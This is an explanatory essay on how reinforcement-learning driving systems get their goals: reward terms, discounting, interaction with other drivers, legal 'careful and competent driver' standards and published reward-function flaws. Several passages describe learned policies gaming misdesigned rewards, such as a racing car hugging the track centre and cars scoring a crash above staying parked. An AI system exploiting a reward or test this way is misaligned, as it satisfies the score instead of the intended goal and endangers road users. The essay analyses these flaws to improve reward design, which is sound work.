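# Specifying goals for reinforcement-learning driving systems that share public roads with people and other automated vehicles

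## What a driving system optimises, and why other road users complicate it

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver. Several developers now train part of that software by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, mostly in simulation, receives a numerical score for the results, and learns to favour actions that score higher. The finished system drives in whatever ways earned high scores, including ways its designers did not anticipate. Someone therefore has to decide what good driving is, express it as a score that a computer can maximise, and check that the trained system drives well among pedestrians, human drivers and other automated cars.

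Most of the hard cases arise in ordinary traffic. Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane on a two-way street. The only way past is the opposite lane, where another driver is approaching, and the centre line is solid, so drivers may not normally cross it. The car can wait, perhaps for a long time, or it can pull out.

Unlike the trolley problem, the thought experiment about killing one person to save five, this example doesn't require anyone to die. Roff (2018) argued in *The folly of trolleys* that the trolley problem had come to dominate the ethics of automated cars and misdescribed how these cars make decisions. A car makes a long series of uncertain choices, and what matters morally is which objectives engineers choose beforehand.

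### Scoring one drive

Reinforcement learning treats driving as a series of steps. At each step the world is in some state: the positions and speeds of everything nearby, the road layout, the signals. The car takes an action, such as braking or steering, and a new state follows with some probability. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the car observes to what it does. The reward function scores each step, and the return is the sum of those scores over the drive. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, write as

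$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. When $\gamma$ is 1, later rewards count in full. Lower values make the policy favour earlier rewards over later ones.

NVIDIA, which makes chips and releases open driving models, gives a small reward function in a developer tutorial. The function adds 1 for progress and subtracts 10 for a collision, 5 for leaving the road and 0.01 per unit of distance from a reference path. It is a teaching example, and NVIDIA advises adding terms once particular failures show up. The tutorial doesn't specify the unit of progress, so here one unit is the stretch of road the car covers in a single step, and distance from the path is in metres. Suppose the car takes three steps to pass a van and is 2 metres off the reference path in the second.

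| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out at once | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | – | – | 2.98 | 2.69 |
| Wait two steps, then pass | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.18 |

Without discounting, the two drives earn the same return, because the road is equally long either way and waiting carries no penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting lowers the return by about half a point.

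Pulling out at once may also end in a collision at step 2, with probability $p$. The return in that case is 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, so the expected return of pulling out is 2.69(1 − p) − 8p. At a 1% risk of collision this is about 2.6, which is still higher than the return from waiting. Waiting becomes the better choice only when the risk approaches 5%. With γ set to 1, any risk of collision makes waiting better.

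Few people would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of a head-on crash to save a few seconds. Setting the right penalty for a crash is a large, separate question, and published reward functions have got it badly wrong. In this example, however, the collision penalty stayed the same, and changing the discount factor, which looks like a technical setting, reversed the answer. Zhu and Zhao found similar fragility across the research they surveyed. They report that designers arrive at reward functions largely by trial and error, and that changing a design or a parameter can produce a substantially different policy.

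The rule of expected utility is to weight the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, then choose the action with the highest total. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and in reinforcement learning the return takes that role. The rule needs probabilities because the car never sees the full state. Roff attributes this to limited sensor range, objects that block the view, and changes in the scene while the computer is still processing it. The van may hide a person about to step into the road. Engineers call this version of the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The car keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in, and the policy maps beliefs to actions.

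### Adding the other driver

That calculation took the collision risk $p$ as given, but on the road it depends on what the oncoming driver chooses to do. Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack*, point out that even keeping to a lane involves requirements about how to respond to others, and that in busier situations such as merging, each vehicle's actions depend closely on the others'.

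The standard model for this is a Markov game. It has several agents, each with its own actions and its own reward function, and the next state depends on what all of them do together. Take the same rewards with γ at 0.9, and simplify. If the car pulls out and the other driver keeps coming, they collide. If both hold back, the car loses two further steps before it gets past. The car's returns are then:

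| | Oncoming driver slows | Oncoming driver keeps coming |
|---|---|---|
| Car pulls out | 2.69 | −8.00 |
| Car waits | 1.77 | 2.18 |

The car's best response, the action that scores highest given what others do, is to pull out if the other driver slows and to wait if the other driver keeps coming. The best policy is therefore undefined until somebody specifies what the other driver does, or at least how likely each behaviour is. On these numbers, the car should pull out only if it estimates the chance that the other driver will slow at more than about 92%. The other driver's best response likewise depends on what the car does, and two different arrangements are stable: the car goes and the driver yields, or the driver goes and the car yields.

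A developer can avoid Markov games by treating everyone else as part of the environment, but the simulator still contains an assumption about how other drivers behave. In the simulation tests of *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on a driving model that writes out its reasoning, other vehicles and pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. Replayed traffic would distort the van case in either direction. A driver who kept coming in the recording won't slow down however carefully the car edges out, while one who slowed for the human originally driving the car will slow again even if the software does nothing to prompt it.

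Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replay insufficient for this reason, and the company, which runs driverless taxis, uses simulated traffic that reacts. NVIDIA has since released a learned traffic model that also reacts, announced in *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. Reactive traffic is a clear improvement, but the developer is still responsible for how readily the simulated drivers yield. Some researchers use self-play, in which copies of the policy drive the other cars, so the behaviour of those cars changes as training proceeds.

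### How people drive and how a system should drive

An automated car needs descriptive statements to predict what other people will do and prescriptive statements to govern its own conduct. How often oncoming drivers brake for a car that pulls out is a descriptive question, while whether the car may make them brake is a prescriptive one. It is easy to substitute one kind of statement for the other.

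Roff makes this distinction for opinion research, where experiments on moral dilemmas show what participants think, which may differ from what they ought to do. She also notes that "normative" can refer to a moral "ought" or to the social habits by which people judge and control one another's behaviour. Large datasets capture the social habits. Hawasly and colleagues give an example that applies directly to the van. Under the UK Highway Code, drivers should not pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. The rule was written for human readers, who supply exceptions and context for themselves, and a developer cannot learn how strictly it should apply from recordings of what drivers do at blocked lanes.

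Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal behind good human driving by searching for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would be optimal. Zhu and Zhao note that several reward functions may explain the same behaviour, so the method needs an extra principle to choose among them. It also assumes that drivers consistently maximise something. Roff cites the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes, two classic results in which people's choices violate the axioms of expected utility. Drivers who do not maximise anything consistently have no simple reward function to recover.

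Data meant to describe how people drive can also reflect judgements about how they should drive. The annotators who labelled driving clips for *Alpamayo-R1* first removed those showing illegal or unsafe driving. If they counted crossing a solid line as illegal, they removed the clips that show how people cross one to get round a van. The paper's list of driving situations includes one category for a car that must wait for traffic before moving round an obstacle, and another called "risky driving", which includes an oncoming vehicle crossing into the car's lane. Passing the van could fall under the first category if filmed from the passing car, or the second if filmed from a car coming the other way.

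### Where goals enter a working system

Training usually starts with imitation. The network learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations, so it acquires their habits as well as their skill. It drives well in situations like those in the recordings, but small errors lead it into unfamiliar ones, where it drives worse and the errors compound.

Reinforcement learning can then refine the imitator. *Alpamayo-R1* describes this process in detail. After two stages of learning from recorded drives and written explanations, the model is trained with a three-part reward. For the first part, a large reasoning model grades the model's explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation. The second part is 1 if the planned motion matches the explanation and 0 if it does not. The third penalises collisions, jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) and distance from the path the human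 driver took. A separate penalty grows as the policy moves away from its imitation-trained starting point, which limits the damage from a noisy or biased reward. Because recorded human driving shapes the objective at every stage, a model trained this way will tend to wait behind a van about as long as the people in the data did.

Many systems also have a planner, which searches for a path at each moment and compares candidates using a cost function. Hawasly and colleagues, writing about the British company Five, separate hard constraints, such as staying off the road boundary and not hitting anyone, from soft ones, such as steady progress and a smooth ride. If an engineer makes the solid line at the blocked lane a hard constraint, the car will wait behind the van until the van leaves, however much another formula rewards progress.

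Finally, a separate check may veto a proposed path. Waymo describes an onboard validation layer that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic law. The company calls this layer a "hard backstop" but also says it is AI-based and draws on reinforcement learning, so some of its judgements are presumably learned too.

Developers disagree about how much of this to keep. Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British developer Wayve, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that combining a rule-based system with a learned one often gives the worst of both. A Waymo executive, quoted in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), replied in effect that the best models still hallucinate and that a car on the road has no refresh button. Each was defending his own company's design. Their positions are also closer than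 these remarks suggest, since Kendall accepts that more data alone will not remove hallucinations and that the architecture has to be safe by design.

### What developers have disclosed

Of the companies with cars on the road, Waymo has been the most explicit about what its driving system optimises. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that Waymo trains its driver by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with rewards and penalties for the driver's actions. An AI evaluator called the Critic supplies feedback. According to the company's 2026 account, the Critic checks for safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth progress and comfortable braking. Waymo says that without a good Critic the driver would risk "grading its own homework". But the driver, the simulator and the Critic may share blind spots, because Waymo says all three derive from one underlying model.

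Wayve has disclosed less about its current practice. In the Sequoia interview, Kendall mentions reinforcement learning only in connection with a 2018 experiment, when the company used a small learned simulator to train a driving policy. He says more about driving style. Car makers want a driving personality that suits their brand, and he says Wayve can clearly separate helpfully assertive from unhelpfully aggressive driving in its human data. Where Wayve draws that line would largely determine how its car responds to the van.

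The evidence on Tesla is mostly second-hand. Merritt's social-media summary of a Tesla presentation lists reinforcement learning as one use of the company's learned simulator. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports a claim by Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, that the company's network can learn subtle value judgements from driving examples. NVIDIA has published the most technical detail, including reward terms, but that detail covers open models that other firms adapt. NVIDIA says it used reinforcement learning on its 2026 model, Alpamayo 2 Super, and that most training in the industry still compares a model's output with recordings, so the model's actions never affect what happens next.

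Waymo, Wayve and Tesla have not published the reward functions behind their commercial systems, so an outsider can learn that a penalty for collisions exists but not how many minutes of delay it equals.

Most of the public evidence on how rewards shape driving comes from simulation. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers, all using the CARLA simulator, and excludes work that trains several agents together. It lists the transfer from simulation to real roads as an unsolved problem. *Alpamayo-R1* includes road tests, but its simulated trials consist of 75 scenarios of 20 seconds each, too short to test a long wait behind a van. The trials also exclude events in which the car strays more than 4 metres from the recorded path, because the rendered images become unreliable. If the human driver in the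 recording waited but the model pulled out and crashed, the results could therefore omit the crash.

### The decisions at the blocked lane

Whoever builds the car has to settle the following, openly or by default:

- whether a good driver may cross the solid line here, and on whose authority;
- how much delay is worth how much risk of a collision;
- which duty gives way when the car cannot obey the line, keep clear of others and keep traffic moving all at once;
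- how far the oncoming driver's safety and time count against those of the passenger;
- how likely that driver is to slow down, and what the car should do if the estimate is poor;
- what other drivers will come to expect, since people who learn that automated cars always wait have less reason to let them through;
- who plays the oncoming driver in training: a recording, a model of human behaviour or a copy of the policy itself;
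- what evidence, before or after release, would show that one of these answers was wrong.

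## Choosing the standard of good driving

Designers of a driving system need a standard of conduct before they can write its reward function. This standard is the description of good driving, in law or ethics, that the reward and constraints should express. The debate has mostly concerned four candidates: following the letter of traffic law, driving as local people drive, matching a careful and competent human driver, and crashing less often than the average driver. These standards lead to much the same behavior on most roads, but they differ when a lane is blocked.

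### Four standards at the blocked lane

Suppose getting past the van takes 6 seconds and 30 metres of road. An oncoming driver at 30 mph covers about 80 metres in that time, so if the two cars start less than 110 metres apart, the oncoming driver has to slow down. At 90 metres the braking would be gentle, around 1.1 m/s². A passing driver who wanted 2 seconds to spare would wait for a gap of nearly 140 metres.

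| Standard | Oncoming car 90 metres away | No oncoming car in sight |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of the law, with an exception for obstacles | Wait | Pass |
| Letter of the law, with no exception | Wait | Wait until the van leaves |
| Local custom | Pull out, if drivers there usually make room | Pass |
| Careful and competent driver | Wait | Pass slowly, watching for anyone behind the van |
| Safer than average overall | Either | Either |

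The law takes up two rows because what is legal depends on the place. In Britain, Rule 129 of the Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if that is necessary and the road is clear. Where the law has no such exception, a car that follows it to the letter stays behind the van until the van moves, which could take an hour.

Even under the British rule, an engineer must decide how much empty road counts as clear. Rule 163, which Hawasly and colleagues cite, is just as imprecise. Under it, overtaking drivers should move back to the left as soon as they can without cutting in, but a program needs a number to define when that is.

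In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) supplied such numbers for parts of the Code and used the resulting checks as a training reward. Under Rule 125, drivers should suit their speed to the conditions. The researchers' version uses the lowest of four speed thresholds, for road layout, other road users, weather and visibility. In offline tests on simulated data, the share of checks their model passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. These figures measure agreement with the researchers' reading of the Code, which a court or driving examiner might not share.

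Custom is easier to quantify because developers can measure it from recordings. If most local drivers pull out when an oncoming car is 90 metres away, and most oncoming drivers lift off the accelerator in response, a model trained on those recordings will learn to do the same. But the recordings also include drivers who were late, angry or looking at a phone.

A "safer than average" standard doesn't determine whether a car should wait behind a van blocking its lane or pull out to pass it, because the standard applies to a fleet's total crashes. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 5 of them at blocked lanes, and an automated fleet has 35 over the same distance, 15 of them at blocked lanes. The fleet meets the standard because it is 65% safer overall, even though it is three times as dangerous to people coming the other way at blocked lanes.

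Crash totals from real roads also miss some bad driving. Streetsblog, an American news site on transport, cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's taxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. The same article notes that crash statistics leave out cars that block bike lanes, obstruct emergency crews or pass school buses. The human average is also a low standard because it includes drunk and distracted drivers.

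### What the law now requires

British courts already judge people's driving against that of a careful and competent driver. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what is expected of such a driver, and dangerous if it falls far below. A court applies this test after the event, to one person's conduct in one set of circumstances. Lawmakers have now adopted the phrase for automated vehicles, but regulators must apply the standard before a vehicle enters service.

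The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the transport secretary to authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally". A vehicle travels safely if it does so "to an acceptably safe standard", and legally if it does so "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The transport secretary must also prepare a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without automated vehicles.

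In June 2026 the part of the Act that contains these provisions was not yet in force and had no start date. The transport secretary also cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation on a draft was due to run until 9 September 2026, and the statement was due to go before Parliament in 2027.

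That draft, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the minimum at matching careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed something higher. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that one would add to international requirements and delay cars that could already prevent injuries. When an earlier government proposed the same minimum, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, and others doubted that the cars could meet the proposed one.

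The Law Commissions, the law-reform bodies whose review led to the Act, had also considered requiring a car to be as safe as a human driver who never has an at-fault accident. At the van, that standard would stop the car from pulling out into a crash, but not from making every oncoming driver brake or from blocking the street for hours.

The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, police collision records are unreliable in some areas, and collision counts arrive too late to inform a decision to authorise. The draft therefore lists ten principles about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, driving predictably and taking care around people most at risk. The department expects cars that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers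 collectively. This is plausible but untested, and a car could behave well in front of an examiner and still fail in rare situations the examiner never sees.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping and has been in force since January 2021, uses the same phrase. It forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and its guidance uses a very simple model driver to decide which collisions were preventable. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. The regulation applies only where a physical barrier separates opposing traffic, so it does not cover the blocked lane.

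In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved a much broader regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the new rules the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The regulation requires these systems to be no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver", as quoted by the Department for Transport. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The forum also adopted a parallel text under a separate treaty. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that countries may then write this text into their own law.

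Officials are still working out what the phrase demands. In May 2026, the British government proposed that each manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies the competent and careful standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises the proposal, under which manufacturers could use either a model of a reference driver or an assessment of behaviour. GlobalAutoRegs also lists another draft, on unreasonable disruption to traffic. Depending on its final wording, it could count against a car that waits behind the van indefinitely.

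### Turning a careful driver into a model

A regulator can assess behaviour much as an examiner does. According to the Department for Transport, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining the "careful and competent driver", for lane-keeping systems, as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. This gives the phrase a recognisable meaning, but an examiner cannot review thousands of simulated near-crashes, so a developer needs a model that calculates what a careful driver would have done in each one.

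Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, represents a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict, meaning someone sober who is already watching the vehicle that is about to create a hazard. The model estimates when this driver would react, counting from the moment events depart from what the driver expected. If a car pulls out from behind a van, the model starts counting when the car's movement no longer fits the expectation that it will stay in its lane.

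*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) uses NIEON as the benchmark for Waymo's software in reconstructions of fatal collisions. The study measures how well a driver responds once in a conflict, but not how well the driver stays out of conflicts. At the blocked lane, good driving is mostly staying out of the conflict.

The newer model, the Reference Driver (ReD), simulates the whole response, including the choice between braking and swerving. Schumann, Engström and colleagues built it with researchers from Waymo and Delft University of Technology, and describe it in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026). Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep surprise low, meaning that what they observe stays close to what they expect and prefer. For a driver, that means staying in lane at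 a chosen speed without hitting anything.

The simulated driver compares possible plans by a quantity called expected free energy, which in its usual form is

$$G(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}[\ln p(o)] - I(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is a plan and $o$ is what the driver would observe while carrying it out. The function $p(o)$ is high for observations the driver prefers, and $I$ is the information the driver expects to gain. The driver chooses the plan with the lowest $G$. The first term works much like a reward function. It penalises lost speed, leaving the lane, harsh braking or steering, small safety margins and collisions, and it penalises harder impacts more. The form of the equation comes from the theory, but the researchers tuned the model's parameters by hand.

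One example shows how the model produces a reaction time. Two cars travel at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, and the one in front brakes hard. The driver behind takes 0.6 seconds to notice, because the modelled driver can detect the braking only from the growing image of the car ahead and cannot see very slow growth. Surprise then builds for another 0.6 seconds until it passes a threshold and triggers a new plan. Moving a foot to the brake takes 0.2 seconds more, for a total reaction time of 1.4 seconds.

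The driver also has to predict what the other vehicle will do. The model generates many possible paths for it and favours those that follow the rules of the road. Once the other vehicle breaks a rule, the model gives more weight to rule-breaking paths.

Schumann and colleagues tested the model in three kinds of emergency. In 896 simulated runs with a braking car ahead, the model's reaction times followed the pattern in an earlier meta-analysis of human drivers, and it took longer to start braking when the gap was longer. For an oncoming car that drifts into the driver's lane, they compared the model with people in a driving simulator in Leeds, using 21 or 22 human drives for each of three angles of drift. Both the people and the model mostly avoided a crash at the steep and shallow angles. At the middle angle, most people crashed, and the model crashed in about 82% of runs.

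The last emergency, a car turning into the driver's path at a junction, is the best evidence that the model generalises, because the researchers did not tune the model on it. They compared 96 runs of each of two versions of the model with 26 people's first responses in a Canadian simulator. Median reaction times generally differed by no more than 0.2 seconds. Elsewhere, when the oncoming car drifted at the shallow angle, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did. Its reaction times also varied less than theirs.

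These results support ReD as a description of how people act in emergencies, but the researchers' own experiments show that this differs from careful driving. When they removed the random variation from the simulated driver's predictions, it avoided every collision in the oncoming-car and junction tests. Removing its assumption that others follow the rules made it react sooner at the junction and avoid nearly every crash. The researchers kept the original model because both changes made it less like a human, and because an early swerve could cause a crash if the oncoming car turned back into its own lane. But fitting the model more closely to people can lower the standard it sets. For example, an automated car that crashed four times in five at the middle angle would match its reference driver.

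ReD also gives little guidance so far on passing the van. Schumann and colleagues assume that the other vehicle does not react to the driver, but getting past a van depends on how the two drivers respond to each other. Waymo (2026) says the model can represent drivers who anticipate a risk and avoid the conflict altogether. That skill would be relevant here, but the three published comparisons with human data all begin with someone else's dangerous move.

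### A developer's own yardstick

Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo, which uses ReD to judge its own cars. This is a conflict of interest, though outright cheating is less of a worry than the many defensible choices in the model, including how strongly the driver dislikes leaving the lane, how many escape plans the driver can consider, and how quickly surprise builds up. When Schumann and colleagues increased the number of escape plans tenfold, the crash rate at the middle angle fell from 82% to 52%. Someone has to decide which of these modelled drivers counts as careful, and that decision determines whether a car passes.

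Waymo can answer that it has opened the model to outside scrutiny. A journal reviewed the paper, university researchers co-wrote it, and Waymo has released the code for research use, including published benchmarking. The company says it is also working with regulators and SAE, an engineering standards body, towards agreement on how to use such models. Without any model, a panel of experts might instead decide case by case, with hindsight, what a good driver would have done.

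Publishing the model helps guard against hidden errors, because other researchers can rerun it, change its settings and check it against new drivers. It does less to address the choice of standard, because it doesn't give anyone outside Waymo the authority to set the numbers. The licence is also non-commercial, which may keep rival companies from using the code to approve their own cars. If each manufacturer explains its own version of the careful driver, as the British proposal would allow, regulators could be comparing cars judged against different standards. A regulator could avoid this by fixing the settings itself and keeping some test scenarios private.

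### When law and custom disagree

The "careful and competent driver" standard doesn't settle every conflict between law and custom, because people who consider themselves careful break some rules daily. They keep up with speeding traffic, roll through stop signs at empty intersections and cross solid lines to get around obstacles.

The main argument for following custom is predictability. Other people plan around what drivers usually do, and a car that behaves differently can surprise them. One respondent to the Department for Transport warned that automated cars that drove too cautiously might provoke human drivers into aggression. Under the draft principles, cars should behave predictably, but they should also obey speed limits and road markings, and any data from human drivers should represent people who follow traffic rules. A developer who followed the draft could not use the speed of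 surrounding traffic as evidence of the right speed.

The Act's phrase "acceptably low risk" of an infraction implies that regulators will tolerate some infractions. Yet a single infraction is enough for the transport secretary to consider suspending or withdrawing an authorisation, so a car that routinely sped with the traffic would give the secretary grounds to do so every day.

Speeding is also the custom that most clearly increases physical danger. A car at 40 mph has 78% more kinetic energy than at 30 mph, and its braking distance is 78% longer. The driver saves a little time, but much of the extra danger falls on people outside the car. People usually defend speeding on the grounds that a slow car in fast traffic causes risky overtaking. That argument has some force on a motorway, where it may justify keeping out of the fast lane, but it is hard to see how it justifies breaking the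 limit on a street with pedestrians.

American regulators dealt with rolling stops in 2022, when Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their driver-assistance software could roll through some junctions at up to 5.6 mph. The software did so only when it detected no one nearby, and a human driver would defend a rolling stop in much the same way. But a full stop also protects people whom the driver or the software has failed to detect.

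The center line protects oncoming traffic. When no traffic is coming, a car that waits behind a stopped van instead of crossing the line protects nobody and holds up everyone behind it. British law reflects this by making an exception for passing stationary vehicles. A developer elsewhere could make the same argument without appealing to custom.

Researchers at Stanford University and Ford have proposed a general version of that approach, which derives a driverless car's exceptions from the duties that human drivers already owe one another. A duty to take reasonable care of other road users could justify crossing the line when the road is clear or swerving over it to avoid a child, but not speeding for convenience. Because the exceptions come from obligations the public already accepts, engineers don't have to invent their own ethics. However, "reasonable care" needs as much interpretation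 as "careful and competent" does. Either standard can rule out forcing an oncoming driver to brake hard, but neither determines whether braking at 1.1 m/s² is acceptable.

In 2025, Waymo researchers published work that bases good driving on what people are entitled to expect of any driver, human or automated. This standard covers collisions and also the braking and waiting that a car imposes on others. It still has to separate what people predict a car will do from what they think it has a right to do, because an oncoming driver may predict that a car will push past a van in its lane and also think it should wait.

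On present evidence, the most defensible standard is to follow the law by default and allow exceptions only where they serve the rule's purpose and leave others no worse off. Designers must still decide how to encode these exceptions and which rule yields when several conflict. The exceptions should be public. The Streetsblog article proposes a plain-language "safety contract" that would tell road users how robotaxis behave around predictable exceptions, including blocked lanes. The entry covering the van could be one sentence: the car may cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if no oncoming driver would have to slow down. Residents who found that too cautious or too permissive could object before the car arrived on their street.

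## Writing the reward and setting the price of a crash

A person can follow a rule against crossing the line when doing so would make an oncoming driver slow down. For a computer that learns from a score, designers must also specify how many points the car loses for making someone slow down, and how that loss compares with the loss for a minute's delay or a collision.

### The usual terms

Most reward functions for driving combine a few kinds of term. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts them into progress, safety, traffic rules and comfort.

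Simple measures of progress can reward the wrong behavior, although progress looks like the easiest part of the reward to measure. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) tried rewarding the car for the share of the route it covers. Under this scheme, a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though most passengers would prefer the cancellations. Many researchers reward speed or distance instead, but a car can collect those rewards while driving away from its destination.

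The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, which treats a scrape in a car park the same as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers therefore scale the penalty with speed. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) multiplies it by 1 + 0.1v, where v is the speed in metres per second, so the penalty for a crash at 15 m/s is 67% larger than for one at 5 m/s. An earlier formula in the 2024 review uses v² + 0.5, which makes the penalty for the faster crash nearly nine times as large, close to the ratio of the kinetic energies.

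Reward terms for traffic law mostly cover lane keeping and speed. In the papers that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed, no reward function enforced speed limits strictly. The penalty grew as the car went further over the limit, so a large enough reward for progress could outweigh it. Knox and colleagues considered basing the penalty on what the law imposes, but legal penalties include fines, hours in court and time in prison, which have no common unit.

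Comfort terms usually penalise hard acceleration, braking or jerk. Nine of the papers in the 2024 review had no comfort term. A comfort term can conflict with safety, because a penalty for hard braking also applies to emergency stops. At the strictest setting Sisask and colleagues use, three seconds of hard braking subtracts 0.3 points, while reaching a waypoint on the route adds 0.25.

Reward functions often have no term for the effect on other road users. If the car pulls out round a van and makes an oncoming driver brake, nobody has crashed, the passenger is comfortable and the car has made progress. The other driver's delay and alarm don't affect the score unless the designer adds a penalty for them.

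Most of the papers in the review simply add the terms together, while others first multiply each term by a weight, often chosen by hand. A few rank the terms by priority instead.

### Outcomes and habits

A reward can depend on outcomes, such as a collision or an arrival, or on habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Adding rewards to guide the learner towards good behaviour is called reward shaping. It is appealing because a drive may last many minutes before its outcome is known, and feedback at every step speeds up learning.

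Good driving habits are sometimes the wrong thing to follow. One 2018 reward function in Knox and colleagues' survey takes off 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, and another 100 for every tenth of a second that the car overlaps the opposite lane. A car that spent four seconds in that lane to get round a van would lose 4,000 points, as many as for hitting 40 pedestrians. A crash also ends the drive, so the car can earn no further reward, but the relative sizes of the penalties are still absurd. The designers presumably wanted to discourage driving on the wrong side of the road, but a blocked lane is one of the few situations in which a careful driver does it.

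Knox and colleagues follow the standard textbooks' advice to reward what the designer wants to achieve and leave the method to the learner. But Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a car rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to do so in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that their own outcome-only reward needed almost no tuning but ignored comfort and lane alignment.

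Some of these complaints are about outcomes missing from the reward. Driving on the wrong side frightens people and makes the car hard to predict, and a designer could penalise those effects directly. But fear and unpredictability are hard to measure in a simulator, whereas distance from the lane centre is easy, so designers will probably keep scoring driving habits instead.

There is a safe way to add hints. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential and written Φ, and adds

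$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward whenever the car moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the destination in kilometres, and γ is 1. Driving a kilometre closer earns 1 point and driving a kilometre away loses 1, so a car that goes round in circles gains nothing. Over a whole drive the additions cancel, except for the potentials at the start and the end. If every ending has a potential of zero, the total is the same whatever the car does, and the hints cannot change which policy is best. A plain bonus for forward movement has no such guarantee, since a car can collect it by circling.

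### Eight checks on published rewards

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied 10 of the papers closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details.

| Check | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for habits without a guarantee that this is safe? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
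| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 scored a drive that ends in a crash above staying parked |
| How many crashes does it accept in exchange for driving? | None of the 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Can the car earn points by behaving badly? | No catastrophic cases, but a racing car hugged the centre of the track at the expense of its route |
| Does it leave out outcomes that matter? | No count given |
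| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count given |
| Did the designers tune it until the car behaved well? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
| Does the paper describe the whole problem, including time steps and discounting? | 1 of the 10 did so thoroughly |

The original paper treats failure on the first four checks as a flaw and failure on the rest as a warning. The journal version, *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023), counts missing outcomes as a flaw too.

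Shaping was as common among the 10 closely studied papers as in the whole set. Eight of the 10 used it, but only two of those acknowledged doing so. None of the eight separated the hints from the real goal or discussed whether the hints were safe.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared three drives: one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, one in which the car never leaves its parking space, and one that reaches the destination. They estimated the return for each, without discounting. One of the 10 papers dropped out because its simulated cars could not crash. These are five of the other nine:

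| Task and year | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving with imitation, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with a separate planner, 2020 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Turning at a junction, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

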